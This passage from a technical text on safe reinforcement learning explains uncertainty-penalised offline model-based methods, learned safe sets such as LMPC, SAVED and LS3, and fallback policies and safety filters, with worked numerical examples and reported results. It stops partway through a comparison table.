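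Their theory guarantees such bands under strong assumptions. The noise must be Gaussian, and the designer must know how quickly the dynamics can change and how complex they are relative to the kernel. Their experiments use neural networks, where the theorem does not guarantee the bands' coverage, so it has to be tested.

### Why demonstrations are awkward training data

Demonstrations cover a narrow range of situations, which limits a model trained on them just as it limits a cloned policy. The model is least reliable in the situations the agent has to enter to improve on the demonstrator. Careful demonstrators also avoid collisions, so the model may have no data on what happens in one unless the team has kept recordings of failed runs.

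Optimisation makes this worse, because a policy that maximises predicted return favours routes whose danger the model underestimates. In the room with three routes, the model was trained only on the detour. It may predict that the short route takes five steps and never ends in a collision, and the policy will take that route every time. An online agent discovers the mistake when it collides, but an offline agent collects no new data that could reveal it.

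### Penalising uncertainty

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, counters this by subtracting a penalty from the reward in imagined runs:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. (This λ is separate from the Lagrange multiplier.) *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single pass through the MBPO loop, with this penalised reward and no further data collection.

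Suppose the uncertainty u is 0.1 per step on the detour, 0.5 on the middle route and 2 on the short one. The penalised returns are then

- detour: −12 − 1.2λ
- middle route: −8 − 4λ
- short route: −5 − 10λ.

The short route is best if λ is below 0.5, the middle route if it is between 0.5 and about 1.4, and the detour if it is higher. If the penalty is too small, the agent exploits the model's errors, and if it is too large, the agent stays with the demonstrator.

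*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports the same pattern for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using data from an expert walking policy. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in imagination by exploiting errors in the model. A λ of 1.0 worked well, but at 2.0 or above the policy was too conservative.

Yu and colleagues prove that if u is always at least as large as the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies

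J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π,

where U(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along π's imagined runs. For the demonstrator's own policy, U should be small because the model has plenty of data there. The learned policy should therefore be almost as good as the demonstrator or better.

The theoretical penalty can be very severe. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, Yu and colleagues' general formula gives λ = 99, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities would cancel 99% of the largest possible reward. They tune λ by hand instead. For u they use the highest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. It can also penalise a state that is random but thoroughly explored. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that methods in this style typically use disagreement between the networks, which targets epistemic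 uncertainty. Another method, MOReL, stops the imagined run once uncertainty passes a threshold, whereas MOPO allows a few uncertain steps if the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the breadth of the data matters a great deal. They tested MOPO on logged data from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. These are the results for a one-legged hopping robot:

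| Source of the data | Behaviour cloning | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a learner tried during training | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| One half-trained policy | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 |
| An expert and a weaker policy | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 |

MOPO had the highest score on all three robots when the data came from a learner's training history, and on none when the data came from one half-trained policy. Yu and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety in that policy's actions made it harder to learn a good model. Demonstrations usually resemble the narrower datasets. The third row is an extreme case, since MOPO did better than cloning on the other two robots with that kind of data.

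With broad data, MOPO could do much better than any behavior in the log. From recordings of a robot running, it learned to make the robot jump while running and earned a return of 4,017. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809 under the same reward. But the recordings came from a million steps of a learner's trial and error, which are far more varied than a set of demonstrations.

Distance from the data is also an imperfect guide to error. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that uncertainty penalties detected wrong predictions well but unfamiliar states less well, because a model sometimes generalises correctly to them. This helps an agent that has to leave the demonstrated path.

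An uncertainty penalty on reward is not a safety constraint. If the data covered the short route best, MOPO would take it despite the 15% collision probability. Wendl and colleagues instead add the uncertainty to the safety cost, and their agent uses the resulting estimate to decide when to switch to a fallback policy.

### Constrained optimisation inside the model

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, apply Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to data generated by a learned model and add a limit on the model's average error. They measure this error by the average KL divergence between the predictions of each pair of networks in an ensemble.

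The method, CMBPO, uses this disagreement in two ways. First, it mixes real data into each update. If α is the share of real data and D the average disagreement, then α must be large enough that

(1 − α)D ≤ d_m,

where d_m is the permitted average. With d_m = 0.2, a disagreement of 0.25 requires at least 20% real data, and a disagreement of 0.5 requires 60%. Second, CMBPO ends each imagined run when the disagreement added up along it reaches a limit. Runs can therefore be long where the networks agree and short where they don't.

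Zanger and colleagues also derive a bound on how much the safety cost can rise in an update. The bound's error term is zero if the policy doesn't change, because the same policy gives the same real results however inaccurate the model is. The exact bound requires the largest model error in any state, which nobody can compute, so the algorithm uses averages and is only approximately safe.

The tests of CMBPO used simulated walking robots that had to keep their distance from walls, keep their distance from a moving object, or stay in a corridor. CMBPO performed as well as the model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The table shows the total safety cost, in thousands, that each method incurred before it produced a policy that met the constraint and reached a set return.

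| Task | CMBPO | CPO | Better of two Lagrangian methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 18 | 527 | 385 |
| Moving object | 58 | 100 | 223 |
| Corridor | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 |

CMBPO caused less total harm mainly because it needed far less training. During training, it followed the constraint slightly less closely than the safe model-free methods did, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poor value estimates early on. It also did badly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

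LAMBDA, by As and colleagues, learns a world model from camera images of 64 × 64 pixels. The model compresses what the agent has seen into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. To represent uncertainty with less memory than an ensemble needs, LAMBDA estimates a probability distribution over the network's weights and draws five models from it. The agent simulates runs in all five, then uses the highest estimated return and the highest estimated safety cost. Using the highest return encourages exploration. It is a form of optimism, which means judging an option by the best outcome consistent with the data.

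Suppose the budget is 25 and the five models predict safety costs of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 27. The average, 21.6, is within the budget, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 27, which is over it, and so makes the policy more cautious. Five models are still a small sample. If 10% of the plausible models predict a serious hazard, there is a 59% chance that none of the five sampled models does.

Of the methods tested, only LAMBDA met the constraint on all six Safety Gym tasks. It needed 1 to 2 million steps, while the model-free methods trained for 10 million steps on most tasks and 100 million on one. LAMBDA failed to learn to push a box to its goal, probably because the robot could see too little. Its average safety cost per step during training was similar to that of the model-free methods, and As and colleagues leave safety during learning as an open question.

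*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) is designed to keep safety costs close to zero. Earlier Lagrangian methods often broke the constraint or failed at the task. One version of SafeDreamer trains the policy on imagined runs of 15 steps, using a Lagrange multiplier to penalize predicted safety cost and a value function to estimate the cost after the last step. Other versions also plan at each step. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero safety cost on various simulated tasks, with either images or simpler sensor readings as input.

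A safety cost near zero can also mean that the robot hardly moves. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) compared SafeDreamer with the paper's own method, ITES, on longer tasks. In ITES, a high-level policy picks a safe subgoal about ten steps ahead, and a low-level policy learns to reach it safely in imagined runs. The subgoals keep those runs short, which matters because the researchers found that their model diverged beyond ten steps.

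| Task | Budget | ITES: success | ITES: safety cost | SafeDreamer: success | SafeDreamer: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183.0 | 0% | 216.3 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

Gorbov and colleagues explain that SafeDreamer's safety cost was low in the first maze because it stood still. ITES was much more useful, but its averages make it look safer than it was. Its safety cost in that maze had a standard deviation of 17.3, which is too large for every run to have stayed between 0 and 25. ITES also starts by taking 30,000 random steps to train its models, which would be unacceptable on a surgical robot. Starting from demonstrations would avoid those steps, but the models would then be trained on fewer hazards.

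Even a model with accurate predictions can lead to unsafe behaviour. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a short delay in execution leaves no time to stop. They also warn that a model that predicts reward can represent two situations as identical when they differ in a way that matters for safety. An engineer should therefore test predictions of the safety cost separately.

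### Testing calibration

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a model calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. This is weaker than Wendl and colleagues' definition, which requires the band to hold everywhere at once, but an engineer can check it on data:

1. Set aside whole runs before training. Neighbouring steps in a run are nearly identical, so setting aside random steps would make the model look better than it is.
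2. For each step in those runs, compute the values below which the model expects the outcome to fall with probability 10%, 50% and 90%.
3. Count how often the real outcome fell below each value, and plot these frequencies against the stated probabilities. A calibrated model gives a straight diagonal line.
4. Repeat the test for predictions several steps ahead, up to the length of the imagined runs.

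Suppose 20%, 50% and 80% of observed outcomes fall below the model's predicted 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, respectively. The model's 80% range, between the 10% and 90% quantiles, then contains only 60% of outcomes, so the model is overconfident. Malik and colleagues summarise the mismatch as the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies, here 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02.

A second, small model is trained to correct the mismatch by converting predicted probabilities into observed frequencies. It needs its own data, separate from both the training and the test runs. On a simulated running task, adding this step to a leading model-based method gave state-of-the-art performance with half as many samples. Predictions must be precise as well as calibrated, since a model that always predicts the long-run average can be calibrated but useless.

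An overconfident model can hide a serious risk. If a model predicts that a robot will stop 50 cm from a person, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the probability of contact is about one in 3.5 million. If the true standard deviation is 25 cm, the probability is 2.3%. During training, the typical signs of overconfidence are real returns well below the model's predictions and real safety costs well above them. An underconfident model is safer but less useful, because the agent rarely leaves the demonstrated path.

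Held-out demonstrations can test the model only in the states that demonstrators visit, so the test set also needs some runs that leave the demonstrated path, made in small steps with a person ready to intervene. The engineer should report the results for those runs separately, because an overall average can hide poor predictions in unfamiliar states. Suppose 90% of the test steps are familiar and the model's 90% prediction interval contains the outcome in 95% of them. The interval could contain the outcome in only 45% of the unfamiliar steps and still reach exactly 90% coverage overall.

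## Planning so that every plan ends where the task was completed before

An agent can explore with a model that is reliable only near the demonstrated path, as long as it leaves the path for just a few steps at a time and always has a plan for getting back.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead and replans after every step:

1. From the current state, search for the sequence of H actions with the lowest predicted cost.
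2. Execute only the first action.
3. Observe the new state and go back to step 1.

H is the planning horizon. Replanning limits the effect of model errors. In the earlier example, where model errors grow by 10% per step, a robot that carried out a ten-step plan without replanning would end up about 16 cm from where it expected to be. If it replans, it measures its position after every step, so its error on the next step is only about 1 cm.

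MPC ignores everything beyond its planning horizon. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If its plans cover one second, they reach only 20 metres ahead, so by the time a wall appears in a plan, the car can't stop before hitting it. A longer horizon would help, but it takes more computation and relies on predictions further ahead, where the model is less accurate. The alternative is to keep the horizon short and restrict where a plan may end.

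### Ending each plan at a stored state

*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) developed this idea for machines that repeat the same task from the same starting state. The method, Learning Model Predictive Control (LMPC), stores every state from every successful run. These states form the safe set. The agent has already reached the goal from each of them, so it has a sequence of actions that works from there.

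LMPC also stores the remaining cost q(s), which is what the rest of the run cost after state s. If several runs passed through s, it keeps the lowest value. The cost here measures task performance, for example one unit per step, and is separate from the safety cost. If ℓ(s, a) is the task cost of one step, the planner at time t solves

minimise ℓ(s_t, a_t) + … + ℓ(s_{t+H−1}, a_{t+H−1}) + q(s_{t+H})

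subject to two conditions: every state and action in the plan must respect the limits, and the last state, s_{t+H}, must be in the safe set. The states in between can be new.

Suppose a demonstration visits the states s0, s1, …, s6 at a cost of one unit per step, so its total cost is 6. The remaining cost is 6 at s0, 5 at s1 and so on down to 0 at s6. An unvisited state x links s1 to s4 in two steps, where the demonstrator took three. With a horizon of two, the run goes as follows:

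- At s0, the only permitted plan is s0 → s1 → s2, with a predicted cost of 2 + 4 = 6. The planner cannot choose s0 → s1 → x, because x is not in the safe set. The agent moves to s1.
- At s1, following the demonstration to s3 would cost 2 + 3 = 5. Going through x to s4 would cost 2 + 2 = 4, and the planner may choose it because s4 is in the safe set. The agent moves to x.
- At x, the plan x → s4 → s5 costs 2 + 1 = 3. The agent follows the demonstration from s4 to the goal.

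The total cost is 5. LMPC now adds x to the safe set with a remaining cost of 3 and lowers the remaining cost of s1 to 4 and of s0 to 5.

With a horizon of one, the agent could not have done this, because a one-step plan from s1 to x ends outside the safe set. It would instead repeat the demonstration in every run, at a cost of 6. The planning horizon therefore limits how much each run can improve.

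An agent can stay outside the safe set for longer than one plan, as long as it always has a way back. Suppose another unvisited state, y, links x to s6 in two steps. When the agent replans at x, it can choose x → y → s6, which lowers the total cost to 4. It passes through two new states in a row, although each of its plans contains only one. But if the only way out of x led to y, the planner would need a horizon of three to enter x from s1, because no two-step plan through x would end in the safe set.

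### Why a plan always exists and cost does not rise

Rosolia and Borrelli prove that the planner always has a valid plan if it has one successful run to start from. At the start of a new run, the first H steps of the previous run are a valid plan. After the agent executes the first action of a valid plan that ends at the stored state s, the rest of the plan still leads to s, and the action recorded at s leads to the next stored state. Adding that action gives a new plan of H steps that ends in the safe set. In the example, the agent at x could finish its old plan by going to s4 and then take the recorded step to s5.

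The same argument shows why cost does not rise. The extended plan costs exactly as much as the old plan minus the step that the agent has just taken. The planner chooses the best plan available, so its new plan costs no more than that. Adding up the steps over a whole run gives

cost of this run ≤ predicted cost of its first plan ≤ cost of the previous run.

In the example, this is 5 ≤ 6 ≤ 6. The agent is guaranteed not to get worse, but it may not improve. If its horizon is too short, it can repeat the same run forever even though a faster route exists.

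In one of Rosolia and Borrelli's simulations, a car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target. The first run took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16. They then gave the 16-step solution to a separate optimisation program, which found no better solution close to it.

The proof assumes that the dynamics have no randomness and that the agent knows them exactly. If a gust of wind pushes the agent somewhere other than x, the rest of its plan may no longer lead to s4. Rosolia and Borrelli acknowledge that disturbances remove all the guarantees. They also assume that the starting state, the limits and the task cost stay the same in every run. The first successful run is easier to obtain. A race car, for example, can usually follow the track very slowly.

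The method can work when all but one parameter of the dynamics is known. In another simulation, the controller did not know the car's maximum acceleration. It estimated this limit over several runs and again reached the target in 16 steps.

Requiring a plan to end exactly at one of many stored points also makes the optimisation slow. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) replaces the points with their convex hull. For linear dynamics, it proves that the planner still always has a plan and that cost does not rise. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) extends the approach to linear systems with disturbances. In its example, the cost settled after four runs and the safe set grew.

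The hull is less reliable for nonlinear systems or when there are obstacles. If one run passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their hull contains the pillar.

### The optimisation problem in SAVED

SAVED, the method behind the knot-tying robot, applies the same principle when the agent does not know the dynamics and has to learn them. At each step, Thananjeyan and colleagues solve

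minimise E[ ℓ(s_t, a_t) + … + ℓ(s_{t+H−1}, a_{t+H−1}) + V(s_{t+H}) ]

subject to

- s_{t+1}, …, s_{t+H} following the learned dynamics model
- ρ(s_{t+H}) > 0
- P(every state from s_t to s_{t+H} is within the limits) ≥ β.

The task cost ℓ is 1 outside the goal region and 0 inside it. The dynamics model is a probabilistic ensemble of five neural networks. Thananjeyan and colleagues train it on the demonstrations, then update it after every run.

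V is a value function that estimates the remaining task cost. Without it, a ten-step plan that starts 25 steps from the goal has a cost of 10 wherever it ends, so the planner has no reason to prefer plans that move toward the goal. Thananjeyan and colleagues initially train V on the remaining costs in the demonstrations. If a demonstration took 34 steps, the target for its tenth state is about 24. Later updates to V reflect what the agent has since learned to do.

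ρ is a density model of the safe set. An agent with noisy dynamics will almost never land exactly on a stored state, so SAVED accepts any state within a distance α of one. With α = 3, for example, a state 2 units from the nearest stored state counts as safe, and a state 4 units away does not. Thananjeyan and colleagues add a run's states to the safe set only if the run ended in the goal region. They can also remove very old states, because the current policy may have forgotten how to complete the task from there.

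The last condition is a chance constraint, and β is the required probability. SAVED enforces it by simulation, using a search procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw many action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the action limits.
2. Simulate each sequence several times in the dynamics model. The results differ because the model is probabilistic.
3. Discard a sequence if more than a share 1 − β of its simulated runs break the limits. Also discard it if any simulated run ends outside the approximate safe set.
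4. Score the remaining sequences by their average cost, including V, and move the distribution towards the best ones.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a few times, then execute the first action of the best plan.

With β = 0.8 and 20 simulated runs, a sequence passes step 3 if at most four runs break the limits. This check is noisy, so a sequence with a true violation probability of 30% still has a 24% chance of passing. A planner that tests hundreds of sequences will probably find some that passed by luck. More simulated runs reduce this error but do not correct mistakes in the model.

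The chance constraint also applies to each plan separately, so β does not set the probability that a whole run stays within the limits. If each executed step had a 1% chance of breaking them, a run of 22 steps would have about a 20% chance of at least one violation.

### How SAVED performed

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested SAVED on four simulated navigation tasks, two simulated robot tasks without safety limits, and the knot-tying task. In the navigation tasks, an object with momentum had to reach a goal in open space, around a large obstacle, past an obstacle with a narrow channel, or through a small gap in an obstacle that surrounded the goal. They compared SAVED with two model-free methods that used the same demonstrations. SACfD begins training with the demonstrations, and OEFD also adds an imitation term. The table gives the average task cost of the demonstrations and the best cost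 that each model-free method reached in 10,000 runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | SACfD | OEFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 73.9 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Large obstacle | 67.9 | 21 | 21.7 |
| Obstacle with a channel | 67.9 | 17.3 | 19 |
| Enclosed goal | 78.3 | 23.7 | 40 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 94.6 | 9 | 60 |
| Picking up and placing a block | 34.4 | 6 | 6 |

On the navigation tasks, SAVED reached comparable costs within 100 runs and never broke a constraint. The model-free methods completed none of these tasks in their first 100 runs. On the two robot tasks, SAVED learned much faster, but both model-free methods eventually reached lower costs. If a good simulator is available, 10,000 runs may be practical, and a model-free method could be the better choice.

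SAVED also did worse on two of the navigation tasks than a planner with a more informative cost, the distance to the goal at every step. That cost led the planner to shorter paths in open space and through the channel. The channel is hard for SAVED because the safe set limits how much its path can change from one run to the next.

On the da Vinci robot, SAVED learned only the part of the task in which one arm wraps the thread around the other. A hand-written program controlled the second arm and the final pull. The first arm had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths, and Thananjeyan and colleagues used a horizon of 10 steps and β = 0.8. SAVED succeeded in more than 75% of its 50 training runs, which together took about an hour. It averaged 21.9 steps in the final tests, compared with about 34 in the demonstrations. All 20 final trials succeeded, and the slowest took 25 steps, although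 20 trials are too few to rule out an appreciable failure rate.

The arm occasionally broke the limits while training with SAVED. Setting β = 0.8 allowed the planner to accept some risk, which Thananjeyan and colleagues found useful because the permitted space was so narrow. They leave a proof of safety to future work.

The same robot also had to trace a figure of eight, and SAVED found a shortcut. The path crosses itself in the middle, and the state recorded where the gripper was but not how much of the figure it had drawn. The safe set therefore contained states from early and late in the task at nearly the same position, so the planner could jump from the first part of the path to the last and reach the goal without completing the figure. The researchers had to divide the path into two segments and train on each separately.

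### What the safe set contributes

To measure the effect of the safe set, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed it and left the rest of SAVED unchanged. The agent could still complete the navigation tasks, but much less often, especially when there were obstacles. Training on the block task became less stable. The safe set did not help on the reaching task, perhaps because it was easy.

A planner with neither a safe set nor a value function did badly on the real robot. It had to plan far enough ahead to reach the goal, which made it hard to find a plan that stayed within the limits. If each randomly sampled action has a 5% chance of taking the arm outside the limits, a 10-step sequence stays inside 60% of the time and a 30-step sequence only 21%. On the figure of eight, the planner used 30-step plans and broke the limits in almost every run.

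The distance α needs tuning. In the task with a large obstacle, SAVED barely explored when α was too small and sometimes could not plan far enough ahead to make progress. When α was too large, it entered unsafe regions early in training. Lowering β caused more collisions, and at β = 0 most runs ended in a collision or another failure.

In the same task, SAVED completed the route consistently with 20 demonstrations and sometimes with ten. It also learned from demonstrations that were safe but took five times as long as its final policy, and it broke no constraints during training.

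### What SAVED assumes

SAVED needs demonstrations that complete the task within the limits, a starting state that is nearly the same in every run, and a fixed, known goal. Someone must also supply a test that the planner can use to check whether a predicted state is within the limits. If the starting policy is unsafe, the task needs a method that can move away from that policy, such as SPACE.

The density model works only when the state consists of a few numbers (fewer than 17 in the experiments). With many dimensions, almost every new state is far from every stored one, so the planner would have to reject nearly everything or use an α so large that the restriction would exclude little. The search is also slow, which makes it hard to control a robot that must react many times a second.

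If the dynamics are deterministic, one success from a state proves that the agent can succeed from there again. If they are random, a state may be in the safe set only because the agent was lucky once. Suppose the recordings of the robot in the room included one successful crossing by the short route, which causes a collision in 15% of runs. Every state on that crossing would enter the safe set, with a lower remaining cost than the detour. The chance constraint could still reject the route, but only if the model had learned to predict the collision.

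### Safe sets from camera images

Camera images contain thousands of numbers, so measuring the distance to stored states no longer works. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compresses each image of 64 × 64 pixels into a code of 32 numbers. The dynamics model, value function and planner use these codes. A neural network, trained to distinguish states in successful runs from other states, estimates the probability that a code belongs to the safe set.

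A simple classifier would learn the wrong lesson from a run that began well and failed near the end, because it would treat all the early states as bad. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train the score f(s) towards

max( 1 if s was in a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ_S · f(s′) ),

where s′ is the next state and γ_S is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ_S = 0.9, a state from a failed run gets a target of 0.81 if the next state scores 0.9. The agent reached a promising state from there, so the earlier state was probably promising too.

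A plan must normally end at a code with a score of at least 0.8. If the planner finds no such plan, it multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and tries again, lowering it to 0.64, then 0.51 and so on. This keeps the robot moving, but it relaxes the restriction exactly when the planner has found no high-scoring way back to where the task was completed before.

LS3 must also recognise constraint violations in predicted codes, which it learns to do from examples. For the navigation and robot-arm tasks, Wilcox and colleagues supplied 50 runs that broke the constraint and 50 successful demonstrations. They suggest collecting such examples under human supervision or from earlier policies.

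The table compares LS3 with a version that had no safe set. It gives the share of training runs that completed the task and the share that broke a constraint, averaged over ten repetitions of training.

| Task | LS3: success | LS3: violations | No safe set: success | No safe set: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 0.5% | 81.8% | 1.9% |
| Two-joint arm | 87.0% | 10.2% | 73.6% | 24.7% |
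| Pushing three blocks | 64.8% | 10.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% |

The safe set increased success and reduced violations on every task, although the reduction in violations was small when pushing blocks. Even with the safe set, the agent broke a constraint in about a tenth of its training runs on the two harder tasks.

LS3 was better than SACfD at the pushing task but, judging by its constraint violations, it was not safer. SACfD broke the constraint in only 3.3% of its runs and completed the task in 42.5%. Wilcox and colleagues attribute the low violation rate to SACfD making less progress and so spending less time near danger. That is probably part of the reason, but LS3 also had more violations relative to its successes, about 17 per 100 completed tasks compared with 8 for SACfD.

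The planning horizon also affected performance on the pushing task. With a horizon of one step, the agent learned quickly and then stopped improving, as in the example with x. With a long horizon, errors in the model made the agent unreliable. A horizon of three steps worked best.

Wilcox and colleagues then used a da Vinci robot to guide a cable around an obstacle. The model had to predict from images how the rest of the cable would bend. LS3 soon became faster than its demonstrations, while two model-free methods failed to learn the task and broke the constraint more often. LS3 learned from 420 successful demonstrations and 150 partly random runs, which is a lot of data for one short task.

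### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods aim to restore some of the guarantees lost by using learned models and approximate safe sets. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored points with a learned function W(s), called a certificate. W should be at most a constant c in the safe region and greater than c elsewhere. Every safe state must also have an action that does not increase W. A plan is valid if it ends where W ≤ c, so the planner no longer has to search a list of points. In simulation, this made planning much faster than with earlier methods.

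Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the planner always has a plan and that cost does not rise between runs. They assume, among other things, that the dynamics are known and that the certificate's conditions hold throughout the safe region. The training procedure looks for sampled states that break these conditions and adds them to the training data, but it does not check the states between samples.

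In *SIT-LMPC*, which deals with noisy, nonlinear systems, Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026), including Rosolia, report that ABC-LMPC, a later relative of SAVED, frequently crashed in simulated car racing. They attribute the crashes to its search, which selects the single best-scoring simulated path. They say this path tends to run close to the edge of the track, where a little noise can push the car off.

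SIT-LMPC instead averages many sampled action sequences, weighting each by exp(−J/τ), where J is its predicted cost and τ controls how strongly the average favours low-cost sequences. With τ = 1, two sequences with costs of 10 and 12 get weights of 88% and 12%. J includes penalties for leaving the track and for ending outside the safe set. No single penalty works well everywhere. In tests by Zang and colleagues, a high fixed penalty made the car slow and a low one made it unsafe. Their method therefore computes a plan for each of many penalty values and chooses the lowest-cost plan that respects the constraints, or the plan with the smallest violation if none does.

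The simulated car stayed on the track in all 150 runs. Zang and colleagues also tested a real one-fifth-scale car on rough grass. It started from laps that a simple controller drove at 2 m/s and raised its average speed to 3.5 m/s without leaving the track. On the same track, ABC-LMPC could not improve without crashing. The researchers had fitted an imperfect dynamics model of the real car in advance, and they leave unknown dynamics to future work.

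*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses that problem by having the agent learn the dynamics while it operates. Each exploratory plan must be safe, and end in the safe set, under all dynamics consistent with the data. This is stricter than SAVED's test, which uses a limited number of simulated runs from five networks that may all make the same mistake.

Suppose the safe set covers positions from 35 to 42 cm, and the plausible models predict that a plan will end between 36 and 44 cm. The agent must reject the plan, even if most of the models predict an end inside the safe set. If further data narrow the predicted range to between 37 and 41 cm, the agent may carry out the plan. The agent therefore has to begin with cautious plans that improve the model, and it can take the faster route only once all the predicted end positions are inside the safe set.

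## Switching to a fallback policy when the predicted cost is too high

At every step, SAVED plans a way back to states where the agent has completed the task before, so the agent can make only short trips away from them. It could go further if a cautious fallback policy were ready to take over at any point. The agent could then act freely as long as the fallback policy could still finish the run within the safety budget. Similarly, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal can let a pupil make mistakes as long as there is still room to stop.

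Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, explains that a fallback lets the agent enter a much larger region, where harm is improbable but not impossible. That region's boundary determines whether the agent pursues the task or retreats. Engineers call this shielding or safety filtering. Versions of this method differ in when they intervene and what they need before the first run.

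### A learned estimate of risk

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy tries to keep the agent from breaking the constraint. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates Q_risk(s, a), the discounted probability that the agent will break the constraint if it takes action a in state s. It satisfies

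Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ],

where c is 1 if the agent is breaking the constraint and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − c is there because a violation ends the episode. If the risk of the task policy's action is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead.

The discount factor γ_risk determines how early the recovery policy takes over. With γ_risk = 0.8, a certain violation five steps ahead has a risk of 0.33, and one six steps ahead has a risk of 0.26. If the threshold ε is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over five steps before the violation, which is too late for a robot that needs ten steps to stop. With γ_risk = 0.9, it takes over 11 steps before the violation.

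The task policy also has to learn from steps on which the recovery policy overrides it. Suppose the task policy proposes moving right, but the recovery policy moves the robot left. If the training data recorded "left", the task policy would never learn what happens when it proposes "right" and might keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action with the real outcome, so the task policy learns that moving right in that state takes the robot left.

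Recovery RL needs no dynamics model or demonstrations of the task, but it does need recordings of violations. A team can collect these under supervision or take them from the robot's earlier work on other tasks. Failed runs that the team has kept are a good source. On six simulated tasks, the method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. On a da Vinci robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times better.

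The protection depends on an accurate safety critic and a recovery policy that lowers the risk, and neither is certain early in training. The critic estimates the risk of the two policies acting together, so its target changes whenever either policy does. A fixed fallback policy makes the estimate easier, because its safety cost in a given state stays the same throughout training.

### Comparing the learner with a fallback

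SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), measures how much safety cost each action would add compared with the fallback policy. Suppose the expected future cost is 0.40 if the fallback acts now and 0.55 if the learner acts first. The action's cost advantage is the difference, 0.15. If the threshold is 0.1, the fallback takes over.

A small threshold can still permit a lot of harm over a long run. An agent that always chose actions just under the threshold could add as much as 0.1 to the total cost at every step, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted total could reach 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The designer therefore has to choose the threshold with the length of the task in mind.

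SAILR trains the learner on a modified problem that includes the interventions but has no explicit constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* argues that this is easier to implement and more stable than constrained optimisation. Safety during training depends on the intervention rule meeting certain conditions. After training, the learned policy runs without interventions, so safety also requires that policy to be nearly optimal for the modified problem. A learner that still relied on the fallback at the end of training could be dangerous without it.

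### Filtering actions with a planner

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, place a predictive safety filter between the learner and the machine. The filter uses model predictive control to look for a plan that begins with the learner's action and keeps the machine safe afterwards. It lets the action through if it finds such a plan and changes the action otherwise. The dynamics model comes from data, and its uncertainty can vary with the state and action. The learner can be any reinforcement learning algorithm.

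Suppose the car that travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop is 45 metres from a wall. The filter checks an action every 0.2 seconds, during which the car covers 4 metres. It allows one more step at full speed, since 41 metres would remain. It blocks a second, which would leave only 37 metres, and brakes instead.

Now suppose the brakes are 4% weaker than the model assumes. The car needs 41.7 metres to stop, and it is still moving at about 2.5 m/s when it reaches the wall. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem that permits violations but penalises them, so it always has a solution. This solution steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works. In this example the car would still hit the wall, but the filter would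 have a plan.

The table compares these methods with SOOPER, which the rest of this section describes.

| Method | When the learner loses control | What the method needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
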